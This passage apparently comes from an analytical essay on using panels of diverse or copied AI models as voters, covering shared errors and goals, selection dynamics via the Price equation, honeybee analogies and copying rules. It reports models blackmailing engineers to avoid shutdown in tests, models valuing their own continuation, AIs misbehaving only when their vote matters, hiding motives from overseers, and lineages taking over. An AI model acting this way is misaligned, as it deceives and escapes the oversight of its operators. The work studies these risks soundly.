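5. Remove candidates that are too inaccurate, then calculate the joint error rate for each remaining pair.
6. For each possible group of four, count the cases in which at least three members wrongly approve a deletion.
7. Compare the best groups with the best single model and with four copies of it.
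8. Test the chosen group again on new cases. Fifteen candidates make 1,365 possible groups of four, and one of them may look good by luck.
9. Put a confidence interval on the final failure rate, and read every case in which all the models were wrong.
10. Repeat the audit when a supplier updates a model, or when the prompts or the kinds of request change. Between audits, use pairs of opposite claims to watch for shared contradictions.

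If no diverse group clearly beats the copies at step 7, the company has no evidence that the extra suppliers make its votes more accurate.

Passing this audit would show that the models seldom misread the same contract. It would show little about whether they have the same preferences, because a factual test does not measure which outcomes a model would choose. That requires a separate test, such as the one in *Utility Engineering* (2025), which compares models' preferences between outcomes and finds that they grow more alike as models get larger. Such results may depend on the setting, since *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries.

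Rare strategic behaviour is harder still to measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying real conversations with a new model to see how it will behave, which makes the test hard for the model to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones, compared with almost 100% of traditional evaluations. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the queries most likely to trigger a behaviour, and can forecast some risks at up to about a thousand times the number of queries tested. However, two models that each misbehave only when their vote would decide something important may show no sign of this in an ordinary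 sample of requests, so both could pass the audit without a shared error.

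## What varying the design does to shared goals

Four models can all interpret a contract correctly and still disagree about deleting an archive, because one gives more weight to saving storage space and another to keeping old records. Copies of one model are less likely to disagree in this way, but if that model has the wrong goal, none of the copies will vote against it.

### The case for copies

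Shulman argued for uniformity using the example of software copies of human brains. Before copying a saved brain, its operators would examine it psychologically, put it in staged situations and inspect the running software. Whatever they learned about its loyalties would apply to every fresh copy, so a thousand copies would need little more testing than one.

Copies that want the same outcome can also cooperate without courts or police. Suppose a group discovers a way to train better workers. If its members were selfish, each could profit by selling copies of itself until the price of their labour collapsed. Members who all cared about the group's aims would refrain from this even without patent law. Shulman called such a group a superorganism, because its members would sacrifice themselves for its aims.

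The same unity could make a group more dangerous. Shulman imagined a surprise attack that would destroy a rival power but also 90% of the attacker's members. Individuals who cared about their own survival would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could treat the loss as no worse than its everyday deletions and replacements.

Voters need much less unity than this. They have to report one another's faults, accept being reset, and not trade favours.

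### Identical copies with selfish goals

Even identical copies can want different outcomes. Forethought points out that human goals are partly about the person who has them, so copies of one human brain could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. The same could happen with AI. Copies with the goal "keep the archive accurate" all want the same outcome, but if the goal is "keep me running", each copy wants a different one. If the company then has room for only three of its four voters, they become rivals with low goal unity, despite their identical design.

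Shulman thought the original would have a reason to prevent this. If A makes two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both, A does best if B and C also care equally about each other. Forethought expects the designers of new AI systems to have more control over such goals than anyone would have over the goals of a copied brain.

Some current models seem to value themselves. *Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It isn't clear whether "its own" refers to one instance or to the whole lineage. Copies that each value only their own instance could turn against each other, while copies that value the lineage could unite against the operator. To find out which a copy values, a tester could ask it to choose between its own continuation and another copy's.

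### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thought Shulman was assuming that a mind's values fit into a small file, which every part of a large system can easily share. Hanson doubted that values can easily be separated from the rest of a large mind. When parts of a system adapt to local circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort. He noted that both evolution and human organisations produce much more sharing of values on small scales, such as within a brain or a team, than across a species or a nation.

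Resetting copies also erases what they have learned. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge these into one mind. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. If the records company resets its voters every week, it protects their goals but loses whatever they learned about that week's contracts.

Hanson also thought Shulman had overestimated the benefit. Agents with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. Four voters who all want an accurate archive may each assume that another has checked the court orders. Property rights, contracts and trade let people with different values cooperate, and a society that already has these institutions could easily extend them to copies.

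These objections are weaker for a small panel than for a world order. Hanson accepted that workers in one range of tasks would probably be copies of a single trained mind, and that this would help them coordinate a little better, but he saw no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. On the other hand, contracts need enforcement, and if AIs ran a singleton, they would also run the courts that companies rely on for it.

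### Can errors differ while goals stay the same?

Ideally, voters would share a goal but not their mistakes. This would be easier to arrange if an AI stored its goal separately from everything else it knew, for example as an explicit *utility function*, a formula that scores outcomes. The operator could then give the same formula to four different networks.

Forethought considers such a separation possible but notes that humans, the one example of general intelligence we have, don't seem to work that way. Their values appear to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. Even a separate goal formula would depend on the concepts in it. If two networks understand "protected file" differently, the same instruction to keep protected files gives them different goals.

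*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the starting model affects the values of models built on it. A reward model scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use the scores to train other models. The study covered ten leading open-weight reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about *agency*, roughly the pursuit of one's own aims, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about *communion*, roughly connection with other people. The difference persisted even when the preference data and fine-tuning process were identical, and the researchers traced it to the pretrained models.

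A preference for certain words is far from a goal, and reward models don't act in the world. But the result is a problem for anyone who wants copies to differ only in their errors. Chang and colleagues' experiments showed that changing the pretrained model is one of the better ways to make errors differ, and it seems to change values too.

One possible solution is to repeat pretraining on the same text, which reduced shared failures nearly as much as changing the text too. Llama and Gemma differ in their data, architecture and developer, so Christian and colleagues' comparison cannot show which of these shaped the models' values. If the data did, models that differ only in their pretraining run might keep similar values while making somewhat different mistakes. A researcher would have to measure both values and mistakes in the same set of models to test this.

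### How similar models' values already are

Models from different developers may share many values without anyone having planned it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of possible events, drawn from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias toward the first one. They then gave each event the score that best explained each model's choices, and compared the scores between models.

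Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar preferences, and the trend held across different types of model. They suspect that overlapping pretraining data causes this, but they did not test it. Part of the trend may also come from the measurement, because smaller models answered less consistently, and random answers make two models look less alike even if their underlying preferences are the same.

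Similar values are not necessarily good ones. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that a model like this may deny having that preference when asked directly.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found even closer agreement. Ten models from different countries made value-related choices in 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and the correlation between each pair of models was between 0.99 and 1.00. However, their choices only weakly matched the values they reported in a questionnaire. An operator should therefore compare models' choices rather than rely on their stated values.

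A correlation close to 1 can still hide a disagreement that matters. Suppose two models score four outcomes for the archive as follows.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All legally protected files survive | 100 | 100 |
| An old, unprotected file survives | 60 | 50 |
| The company frees the space it takes up | 50 | 60 |
| A protected file is lost | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.98. But whenever the company has to choose between keeping an old file and freeing up space, model A keeps the file and model B deletes it.

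*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave models situations in which two values conflict and focused on those where their responses differed most. Models from the same provider generally had similar priorities. All the Claude models, for example, gave high priority to ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. For some other values, priorities depended more on the individual model than on the provider. The study selected cases with strong disagreement, so it does not show how common disagreement is, but it suggests that voters from several companies could agree on nearly all routine requests and split on the hard ones.

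A model's values also depend on its deployment context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that a model's overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable across contexts, but the rates at which it would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors. Changing the context had far more influence than rewording the question or reordering the options. Two copies of one model may therefore weigh a case differently if one works as an auditor and the other as a customer adviser. Giving copies different roles could even do more harm than good, since varying the prompts brought no clear gain in accuracy on mathematics problems.

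### Teaching different models the same character

Developers could try to make up for differences between designs by training every model towards the same written description of good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied how well such training carries over to new situations in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Anthropic had found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down.

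The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists them and explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
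| More examples with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples did as well as a set 28 times larger, although they were much less like the tests. The explanations seem to have been crucial. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite the advice to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, the model misbehaved 19% of the time. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs together lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

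Training on cases that resembled the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never used blackmail in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. An operator who compared two models only on familiar dilemmas could easily conclude wrongly that they share a goal.

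A model's trained character may also be tied to its name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. A company that renames its voting copies "Auditor 1" and "Auditor 2" might weaken the effect of the training that made them agree.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training a model, between pretraining and the later stages, on documents about AI behaviour. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AIs. The documents and tests differed from Anthropic's, so the two results don't directly contradict, but they give little reason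 to assume that the same documents will affect every design in the same way.

Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also notes that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This makes it harder to check whether two models cast the same vote for the same reasons.

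*Utility Engineering* tried a more direct approach, training a model's preferences to match those of a simulated assembly of citizens. This reduced the model's political bias, including in new scenarios. If it also worked on other designs, developers could train them all towards one target. To test this for a diverse population, researchers would need to train models from several developers this way and compare their choices in unfamiliar situations.

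### One interpreter or several

An institution could also avoid relying on each AI's own version of the goal. Forethought describes two ways to check that an AI is still loyal. Checkers can compare its goal with their own understanding of the original, or one central source can interpret the goal while checkers confirm that the AI intends to do what that source wants.

Forethought tentatively favours a central interpreter if the goal is complex. The institution can devote substantial resources to interpreting the goal correctly. Checkers can test whether an AI correctly predicts the interpreter's rulings and, separately, whether it is motivated to follow them. Both are clearer questions than whether it shares a long list of values. In an unfamiliar situation, a loyal AI will ask for a ruling, while an AI that relies on its own approximate copy of the goal may act without asking. If each part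 of the institution keeps its own version of the goal, the versions may come to differ slightly, and the resulting conflict could be worse than an imperfect ruling that everybody follows.

A central interpreter would help the records company use different models. If it rules that payroll records from before 1950 are historically important, the four voters only have to decide whether a file is such a record. They don't have to agree on what counts as historically important, and they can still make different mistakes about dates. They do still have to be motivated to follow the ruling, and that motivation also comes from training.

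If a central interpreter misunderstands the goal, every loyal AI will carry out the mistake. Forethought suggests having several interpreters and settling their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling. The interpreters could also be either identical copies or different designs, but disagreements among them come to light before they can do harm. The arrangement also depends on quick communication, so it would not work between distant stars.

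The voters' goals don't have to match perfectly. Forethought gives the example of an AI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction. It doesn't have to judge every borderline case as its makers would, as long as it stops all flagrant violations and rarely interferes with ordinary life. Two designs with slightly different values may be close enough for a narrow job like this.

### When the shared goal is wrong

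All these ways of keeping a goal stable work just as well for a bad goal. Shulman wrote that copies of one saved state could fill an army, a civil service and a police force. A government staffed this way could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He concluded that superorganisms increase the danger of a singleton with bad values, although they reduce the danger from unrestrained competition.

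Forethought acknowledges that its methods for preventing drift would also block changes from reflection and learning, which many people would want. If the master copy contains a moral mistake, each reset restores it. Correcting the mistake may also conflict with the models' preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, larger models were less willing to accept futures in which their preferences had reversed, although the paper found no sign that they actively resist such changes.

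Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) believe that perfect alignment is impossible, so in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* they argue for AIs with deliberately different goals. In their proposal, AIs that are each partly aligned with different human values compete, cooperate and restrain one another's extremes, and no single system may dominate. King's College London summarises the proposal for a general audience in *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026).

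*Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution* gives a proof that no procedure can tell, for every possible AI, whether its behaviour will settle down. The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. An AI could run any program in the background and give answers that settle down if the program stops and keep changing if it doesn't. A procedure that could tell whether any AI's behaviour will settle down could therefore also tell whether any program will stop, which Turing showed to be impossible.

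The proof rules out a single test that works for every possible AI. It does not show that any particular AI is misaligned, or that nobody can verify an AI built to be easy to check. Turing's result applies to ordinary software too, and engineers still prove useful things about particular programs. A time limit also changes the problem, because anyone can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for an hour. The proof is a good reason not to expect perfect guarantees, but not a reason to give AIs different goals.

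The supplement makes a separate argument for diversity. If AIs are independent and have unrelated objectives, the probability that all of them behave harmfully falls exponentially as their number grows. With five such AIs that each have a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all five do is 0.001%. The chance that at least one does is 41%, however, so diversity helps only if the others can stop it. The argument also assumes independence, and the similar values of current models are evidence against that assumption.

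Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also ran ten ethical debates in each of two groups and analysed 1,029 comments. In one group, commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude debated with a human who tried to provoke them. In the other, open models debated with two other open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, instructed to argue for extreme positions. The researchers used software to detect changes of opinion by measuring the meaning, emotional tone and complexity of each comment. The commercial models seldom changed their position, while the open models often did and expressed a wider range of views.

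The researchers see this flexibility as a source of resilience, because other AIs can influence a system that goes wrong. But other AIs may be able to talk such a system into a harmful view as easily as out of one. The paper reports that the provocateurs made open models take riskier positions on subjects such as euthanasia. The two groups had different provocateurs as well as different models, so we can't tell how much of the contrast came from each. The AIs also received their roles through prompts, which change how a model is used rather than how it is designed. The reported results are about opinions in a debate, so they don't show one AI stopping another from doing harm.

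Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone, reject the hope that having many AIs will protect us. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a thousand AIs are no safer than one if they all care about slightly different strange things. In their view, people will flourish in the long run only if at least some of the AIs specifically want them to. If developers could make one AI in ten good, they could build many and hope that the good ones would bargain on our behalf, perhaps for a tenth of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are nowhere near that success rate.

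Different unwanted goals can also lead to the same action. An AI that wants to fill the archive with its own writing and one that wants to use the machines for calculations would both vote to delete the files. But the argument depends heavily on how often developers succeed in giving an AI acceptable goals. If they usually succeed, several separately trained AIs could outvote a bad one, provided the failures don't have a common cause. A vote won't help if developers almost always fail.

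Shulman describes a case in which different goals would be useful. Two countries that distrust each other, each governed by copies from a different lineage, sign a treaty against dangerous technology. Joint teams with members from both lineages inspect both countries. Any member can raise the alarm alone, all messages are short and public, and regular resets stop the inspectors from taking secrets back to their own countries. The lineages don't need to share goals, because each has its own reason to expose the other side's cheating. But each country is safe only because its own inspectors are loyal to it. If neither lineage cared about the people it represented, the two could agree to ignore the treaty.

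## How differences let selection act, and copying rules that limit it

Two lineages can monitor each other only while each makes up a substantial share of the population. An operator who makes slightly more copies of one can upset that balance without intending to.

### The Price equation

The *Price equation*, which the American scientist George Price published in 1970, gives the change in the average of any trait from one round of copying to the next:

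Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E[w × Δz] / w̄

Here z measures how much of the trait an instance has, such as the weight it gives to freeing storage space, and z̄ is the population's average. An instance's w is the number of instances in the next round that derive from it, counting the instance itself if it keeps running, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the difference in z between an instance's successors and the instance, and E is the average over the population.

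The average trait changes for two reasons. The covariance term measures selection, and it is positive if instances with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The other term measures imperfect inheritance, meaning that successors differ from the instance they derive from. Instances that leave more successors have more weight in this term. Dividing by w̄ removes the effect of overall population growth.

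Hendrycks points out that the equation requires only that successors resemble their predecessors, so it applies equally to software that an operator copies, edits or retrains.

If every instance has the same z, the covariance is zero, however unevenly the operator copies them. Instances of one design may still differ in habits they picked up in service. If z includes only what a new copy inherits, the selection term is still zero. If z also includes the habits, the covariance can be positive, but every new instance from the master copy starts without them, so the inheritance term cancels the gain.

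### Two lineages

Suppose lineage A makes up 10% of a population and lineage B the rest. In every round, the operator makes 1% more copies per instance of A than of B. Let z be 1 for A and 0 for B, so z̄ is A's share, p. The copies are exact, so the inheritance term is zero, and the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in w. In the first round the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0009, which raises A's share by about 0.09 percentage points.

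The ratio of A to B starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each round, so A reaches half of the population after t rounds, where 1.01^t = 9. Solving for t gives ln 9 / ln 1.01, or about 221 rounds.

| Rounds | A's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 23% |
| 221 | 50% |
| 442 | 90% |
| 683 | 99% |

A needs 221 years to reach half with one round a year, but nine days with one round an hour. Hendrycks similarly argues that the number of generations is what matters for AI in general, and that several AI generations could fit into minutes. Very small advantages also matter if an institution lasts long enough. With an advantage of one part in a million, A reaches half after about 2.2 million rounds, and Forethought thinks AI-run institutions could last for millions of years.

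The calculation doesn't depend on why the operator prefers A. Suppose A reads scanned pages a little faster and also happens to give a weight of 60 to freeing storage space, while B gives it 50. The population's average weight rises from 51 to 55 over 221 rounds, although nobody has compared the lineages' goals and the goal doesn't affect reading speed. In species that reproduce sexually, each generation shuffles the parents' genes, which gradually separates a useful gene from its neighbours. Copying a model copies all its parameters together, so A's goal spreads with its reading speed for as long as the operator copies A whole.

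In a small population, one lineage can also take over by luck. If the operator replaces old instances with copies of randomly chosen ones, and neither lineage has an advantage, one will eventually replace the other. The probability that A takes over equals its starting share, 10%.

### Wild animals, farm animals and AI

Hendrycks expects selection among AIs to favour traits that most people would not want. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. For example, one company may tell its agents never to break the law, and another may tell them only not to get caught. Agents under the looser rule have more options, so they will generally do better, and other companies will adopt those agents. Once an agent has worked well for a year, its owners may also stop checking it so closely.

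Hendrycks bases the claim that diversity speeds up adaptation on the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that the rate of adaptation is directly proportional to variation. The theorem follows from the Price equation when the trait is fitness (w) itself, because the covariance of w with itself is its variance. Only differences that affect w therefore matter. Designs that an operator copies at equal rates add nothing to the variance of w, however much they differ in other ways.

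In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for selection, but they don't think it follows that AIs will be selfish. They compare AI systems to domestic animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Such breeding meets the conditions for selection just as well as life in the wild does, but it has the opposite effect on aggression. So far, people decide which AI systems to develop and release, and they can be expected to weed out systems that look deceitful or power-seeking.

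Boudry and Friederich don't think competition between companies changes this by itself. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish accidents. They add that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army could breed AIs to kill. If AIs started copying themselves without human supervision, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous.

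The company that runs the archive controls which voters it copies, so domestication is the better comparison for its population. But the figure of 221 rounds is the same for breeding as for natural selection. A breeder can select only for visible traits, and Boudry and Friederich mention that potato breeders have often ended up with poisonous plants because a dormant gene became active again. They also mention what Darwin called *unconscious selection*, in which people change a breed without planning to, by favouring certain animals. A manager who keeps ordering more of the faster model changes the population of voters in the same way.

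An intelligent AI might work out what its breeders want and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how selection made it selfish. They also see no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair answer to the claim that selection will create selfish AIs. It is less reassuring about a diverse population, where one design may have acquired an unwanted goal in training and selection only has to spread it.

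### How much copies of one design vary

Digital error correction leaves few differences between copies of one design for selection to act on. Forethought adds that frequent resets would remove much of the variation that arises in use, and that supervisors who test the AIs would probably notice a bug that was spreading itself like a virus.

Living cells copy DNA very accurately. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most about one mutation per ten billion base pairs copied in animals, plants and fungi. A computer can do better because it can compare every bit of a copy with the master and discard the copy if anything differs.

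The argument works well for a population with one design but hardly applies to a population with several. Error correction preserves the difference between A and B as faithfully as everything else about them, and resetting an instance of A produces another instance of A. Forethought mentions that values would mostly not outcompete one another if AIs were equally good at practical tasks whatever their final goals. Even then, a goal could spread because the lineage with that goal read scans faster.

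Even a uniform population can start to evolve if the operator copies memories. Suppose one of four identical voters learns that requests from a certain director are nearly always valid, and stops opening the contracts behind them. It then handles more requests per hour than the other three. If the company uses that voter's memory to start its next ten voters, all ten will skip the contracts. If it starts them from the master copy instead, the habit ends when the original voter is shut down. Resets to the master copy are harder to use for work that requires months of background knowledge. For such work, Forethought suggests supervisors that know less of the background, and so have had less chance to drift, and that only have to stop catastrophic actions.

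### Honeybee colonies with many fathers

The queens of most social insects mate with only one or two males, so their daughters, the workers, are close relatives. Many biologists see this as a major reason why workers cooperate. A honeybee queen mates with about 6 to 20 males and stores their sperm. Male bees have only one set of chromosomes, so two workers have a relatedness of 3/4 if they share a father and 1/4 if they don't. If n fathers contribute equally, the average is 1/4 + 1/(2n), which is 0.75 for one father and 0.29 for twelve. A queen that mates many times therefore has daughters that are much less closely related to each other, and she risks more encounters with predators.

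Researchers have measured what the colony gets in return.

| Outcome | Fewer fathers | More fathers |
|---|---|---|
| New colonies that survived their first winter | None (one father) | About 25% (many fathers) |
| Commercial colonies that survived ten months | 17% (fewer than seven) | 48% (at least seven) |
| Samples with *Varroa* mites | 47% (15 fathers) | 10% (30 fathers), 14% (60 fathers) |

The winter figures come from *Genetic Diversity May Be the Key to New Honey Bee Colony Success* (Mattila and Seeley, 2007). Within two weeks of moving into new nests, the diverse colonies had built 30% more comb and stored 39% more food than the single-father colonies. By the end of summer the diverse colonies had five times as many bees, and by December all the single-father colonies had starved.

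Genetic diversity can also help bee colonies resist disease. In *Intracolony genetic diversity significantly affects the incidence of American foulbrood disease*, Tarpy and Seeley (2006) describe inseminating queens with sperm from one male or from ten and exposing the colonies to a bacterium that kills larvae. The colonies with ten fathers had markedly less disease at the end of the summer. *Queen bee promiscuity boosts hive health* (2006), a Cornell University report on this work, lists 24 colonies with ten fathers and 25 with one. In 20 other colonies exposed to naturally occurring diseases, Tarpy and Seeley again found less disease among the larvae of the diverse colonies.

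The survival rates for commercial colonies in North Carolina State University's *Researchers Find Genetic Diversity Key to Survival of Honey Bee Colonies* are weaker evidence. The researchers followed 80 existing colonies and did not control how often the queens mated, so queens with few mates may have had other problems.

Delaplane, Pietravalle and colleagues (2015), in *Honey Bee Colonies Headed by Hyperpolyandrous Queens Have Improved Brood Rearing Efficiency*, found fewer mites in colonies whose workers had more fathers. Average relatedness falls only from 0.28 with 15 fathers to 0.26 with 60, so general variety among the workers is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers suggest that more fathers give a colony a better chance of including a rare gene for resistance. That would be a reason to add a fifth or sixth AI design even when the first four already differ a great deal.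 But the result rests on 60 samples, and they mention a German study of 30 colonies that found no link between mites and the number of mates.

The overall effect of diversity on disease is probably smaller than these experiments suggest. Soper, Ekroth and Martins (2021), in *Direct evidence for increased disease resistance in polyandrous broods*, combined eight studies of multiple mating, nearly all on bees. Multiple mating reduced the harm from parasites by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect, and there were signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

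Diversity also isn't always the best defence. *Host–parasite genotypic interactions in the honey bee* notes that if a parasite never varies, a population of only resistant individuals has the lowest infection rate. Similarly, if the records company faced a single known attack and one model withstood it, four copies of that model would be the safest panel. A diverse panel becomes more useful when attackers keep trying new attacks.

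Differences among honey bee workers have benefits besides disease resistance. Workers with different fathers start fanning a hot nest at different temperatures, and *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (2004) found that this keeps the temperature steadier, because the whole colony does not react at once. Identical AIs with the same threshold for raising an alarm would all raise it or all stay silent.

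These experiments measured the benefits of diversity but not how much extra conflict it causes. The conflict is limited because workers can't mate, so a family of workers that benefited from the colony's work could not found its own colonies. According to *Sperm mixing in the polyandrous leaf-cutting ant Acromyrmex echinatior*, multiple mating evolved in social insects only after workers had permanently lost the ability to mate and reproduce sexually. An AI operator could follow the same order by removing the voters' control over copying before adding different designs.

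Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers eat most of them, and lower relatedness among workers encourages this. In a colony with one father, a worker's relatedness is 0.375 to another worker's son and 0.25 to the queen's son. With twelve fathers, her relatedness to another worker's son falls to about 0.15, so she does better to protect the queen's eggs and destroy other workers' eggs. Voters from different lineages may likewise have more reason than identical copies to report a voter that tries to spread itself.

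*The Potential of Instrumental Insemination for Sustainable Honeybee Breeding* explains that the advantage a honeybee colony gets from having many fathers is not heritable, because each daughter queen has only one father. Breeding from the strongest colony therefore does not preserve that advantage. Similarly, an AI operator who sees a diverse panel do well and makes more copies of its most accurate member will lose the advantage that came from the mixture.

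### Bodies that start from one cell

Most animals solve the problem of conflict in the opposite way. An animal's body grows from a single fertilised egg, so all its cells start with the same genes. Evolution can still happen inside the body, since a cell may mutate and multiply faster than its neighbours, which is how a cancer grows. But the cancer normally dies with the animal, because only eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation, and the next body also starts from one cell.

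Some slime moulds lack this bottleneck. When food runs out, cells that normally live separately crawl together and form a stalk with spores on top. The cells in the stalk die, while those in the spores can reproduce. Because the cells may come from different families, a family that puts more than its share of cells into the spores can spread by exploiting the others.

Starting each body from a fertilised egg removes the changes that individual cells have accumulated, roughly as copying from a master does for a lineage. But if the egg carries a harmful mutation, every cell in the body inherits it, and a uniform AI population is equally exposed to a flaw in its master copy. Honeybee colonies show that strict control over reproduction can also work with a varied workforce, which is the combination a diverse AI population would need.

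### Rules for copying

Suppose the records company runs four lineages, A to D, and wants to keep their differences without letting any one lineage take over. It could adopt five rules.

1. **One master copy per lineage.** Every new instance comes from its lineage's stored master, and the company checks that the copy is exact.
2. **Fixed shares.** Each lineage always has a quarter of the instances. If the company needs more voters, it adds the same number from each.
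3. **No copying by performance.** Speed, accuracy and customer ratings don't affect how many instances a lineage gets.
4. **No passing on of memories.** A new instance may read the company's official records, but not the notes or habits of an earlier instance.
5. **Scheduled resets.** Each instance goes back to its master copy on a fixed date, much as Shulman proposed for copied brains.

Fixed shares keep the selection term for differences between lineages at zero, because every lineage has the same average w. They also stop shares from changing by chance. The rules on master copies and memories keep the inheritance term at zero, apart from the habits that each reset removes. The ban on copying by performance matters when the company revises the shares, which it will have to do if it adds a fifth lineage or a supplier goes out of business.

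The resets should happen on a fixed schedule because resetting only troublesome instances is a form of selection. Voters that had learned to look cooperative would keep their memories longer than voters that objected openly. The company may still need to reset a voter early in an emergency, but it can then reset the others too.

Forethought warns that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might also matter morally. AI systems' minds could be very different from ours, so they might not experience a reset as a harm, but nobody knows yet.

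None of this works if the voters can copy themselves or edit the master copies. So the software that makes copies should not take instructions from the voters, and changing a master copy should require people or systems outside the panel.

### How selection returns

A company can follow all five rules and still let one lineage take over, because a lineage can gain influence without gaining instances. The Price equation applies here too, with w as the factor by which an instance's influence grows each round.

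This happens most easily through task allocation. Suppose each of four lineages has 25 instances, and a dispatcher gives every new request to whichever instance is free. If A needs 6 minutes per request and the others need 12, A will handle 40% of the requests with 25% of the instances. The company may then notice that A's machines are the busiest and buy more of them. To prevent this, it can assign requests at random and set each lineage's share of decisions instead of its share of instances.

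Vote weights can change in the same way. Suppose a program cuts a lineage's weight by 1% after each wrong vote. If A is wrong 5% of the time and a rival lineage is wrong 10% of the time, and A starts with 10% of their combined weight, A will hold half of it after about 4,400 votes, even if no one makes any copies. Equal weights may not reduce accuracy much, since weighting by accuracy helped Kohli's nine judges only a little.

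Retraining is harder to control. Hendrycks argues that traits can pass between generations even when developers train each model from scratch, because developers reuse data, architectures and training environments that worked well, and because new AIs may imitate old ones. Suppose the company retrains all four lineages every year on decisions that passed review, and A wrote 40% of them. Each lineage keeps its quarter share, but B, C and D learn to judge more like A. Putting A's best answers into every copy's prompt as worked examples could have a similar effect without training. The company can reduce the problem by training on cases that people or ordinary software have answered, and it can compare each new version with the old master copy to see whether the lineages are becoming more alike.

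Replacement after failure can have the same effect as extra copying. Suppose 1% of A's instances and 2% of B's break down in each round, and the company fills each gap with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The ratio of A to B then grows by a factor of 0.99/0.98, or about 1%, per round, so A goes from 10% of the population to half in about 216 rounds. Replacing each failed instance with a copy from the same lineage prevents this. If the company also counts frequent disagreement with the majority as a failure and replaces those voters, it removes the independent judgement they were meant to provide.

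Some selection happens outside the company. Boudry and Friederich note that firms often borrow features from their rivals' products, so product lineages mix. They take this as a sign that technology evolves less like wild species. Borrowing may also make suppliers' designs more similar each year, even if a customer who wants four independent designs follows every rule.

### What the rules cost

If performance can't affect copying, good variants can't spread either. Suppose lineage A is wrong 5% of the time and the other three lineages are wrong 10% of the time. If a single instance handles each request and each lineage handles a fixed quarter of the requests, the error rate is 8.75%, compared with 5% if A handled them all.

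A population that never changes is also easier to attack. Honeybee parasites evolve, but each new colony has a fresh mixture of genes to resist them because its queen mates with many males. If an attacker finds a message that makes three of the company's four designs approve a deletion, each scheduled reset will restore that weakness.

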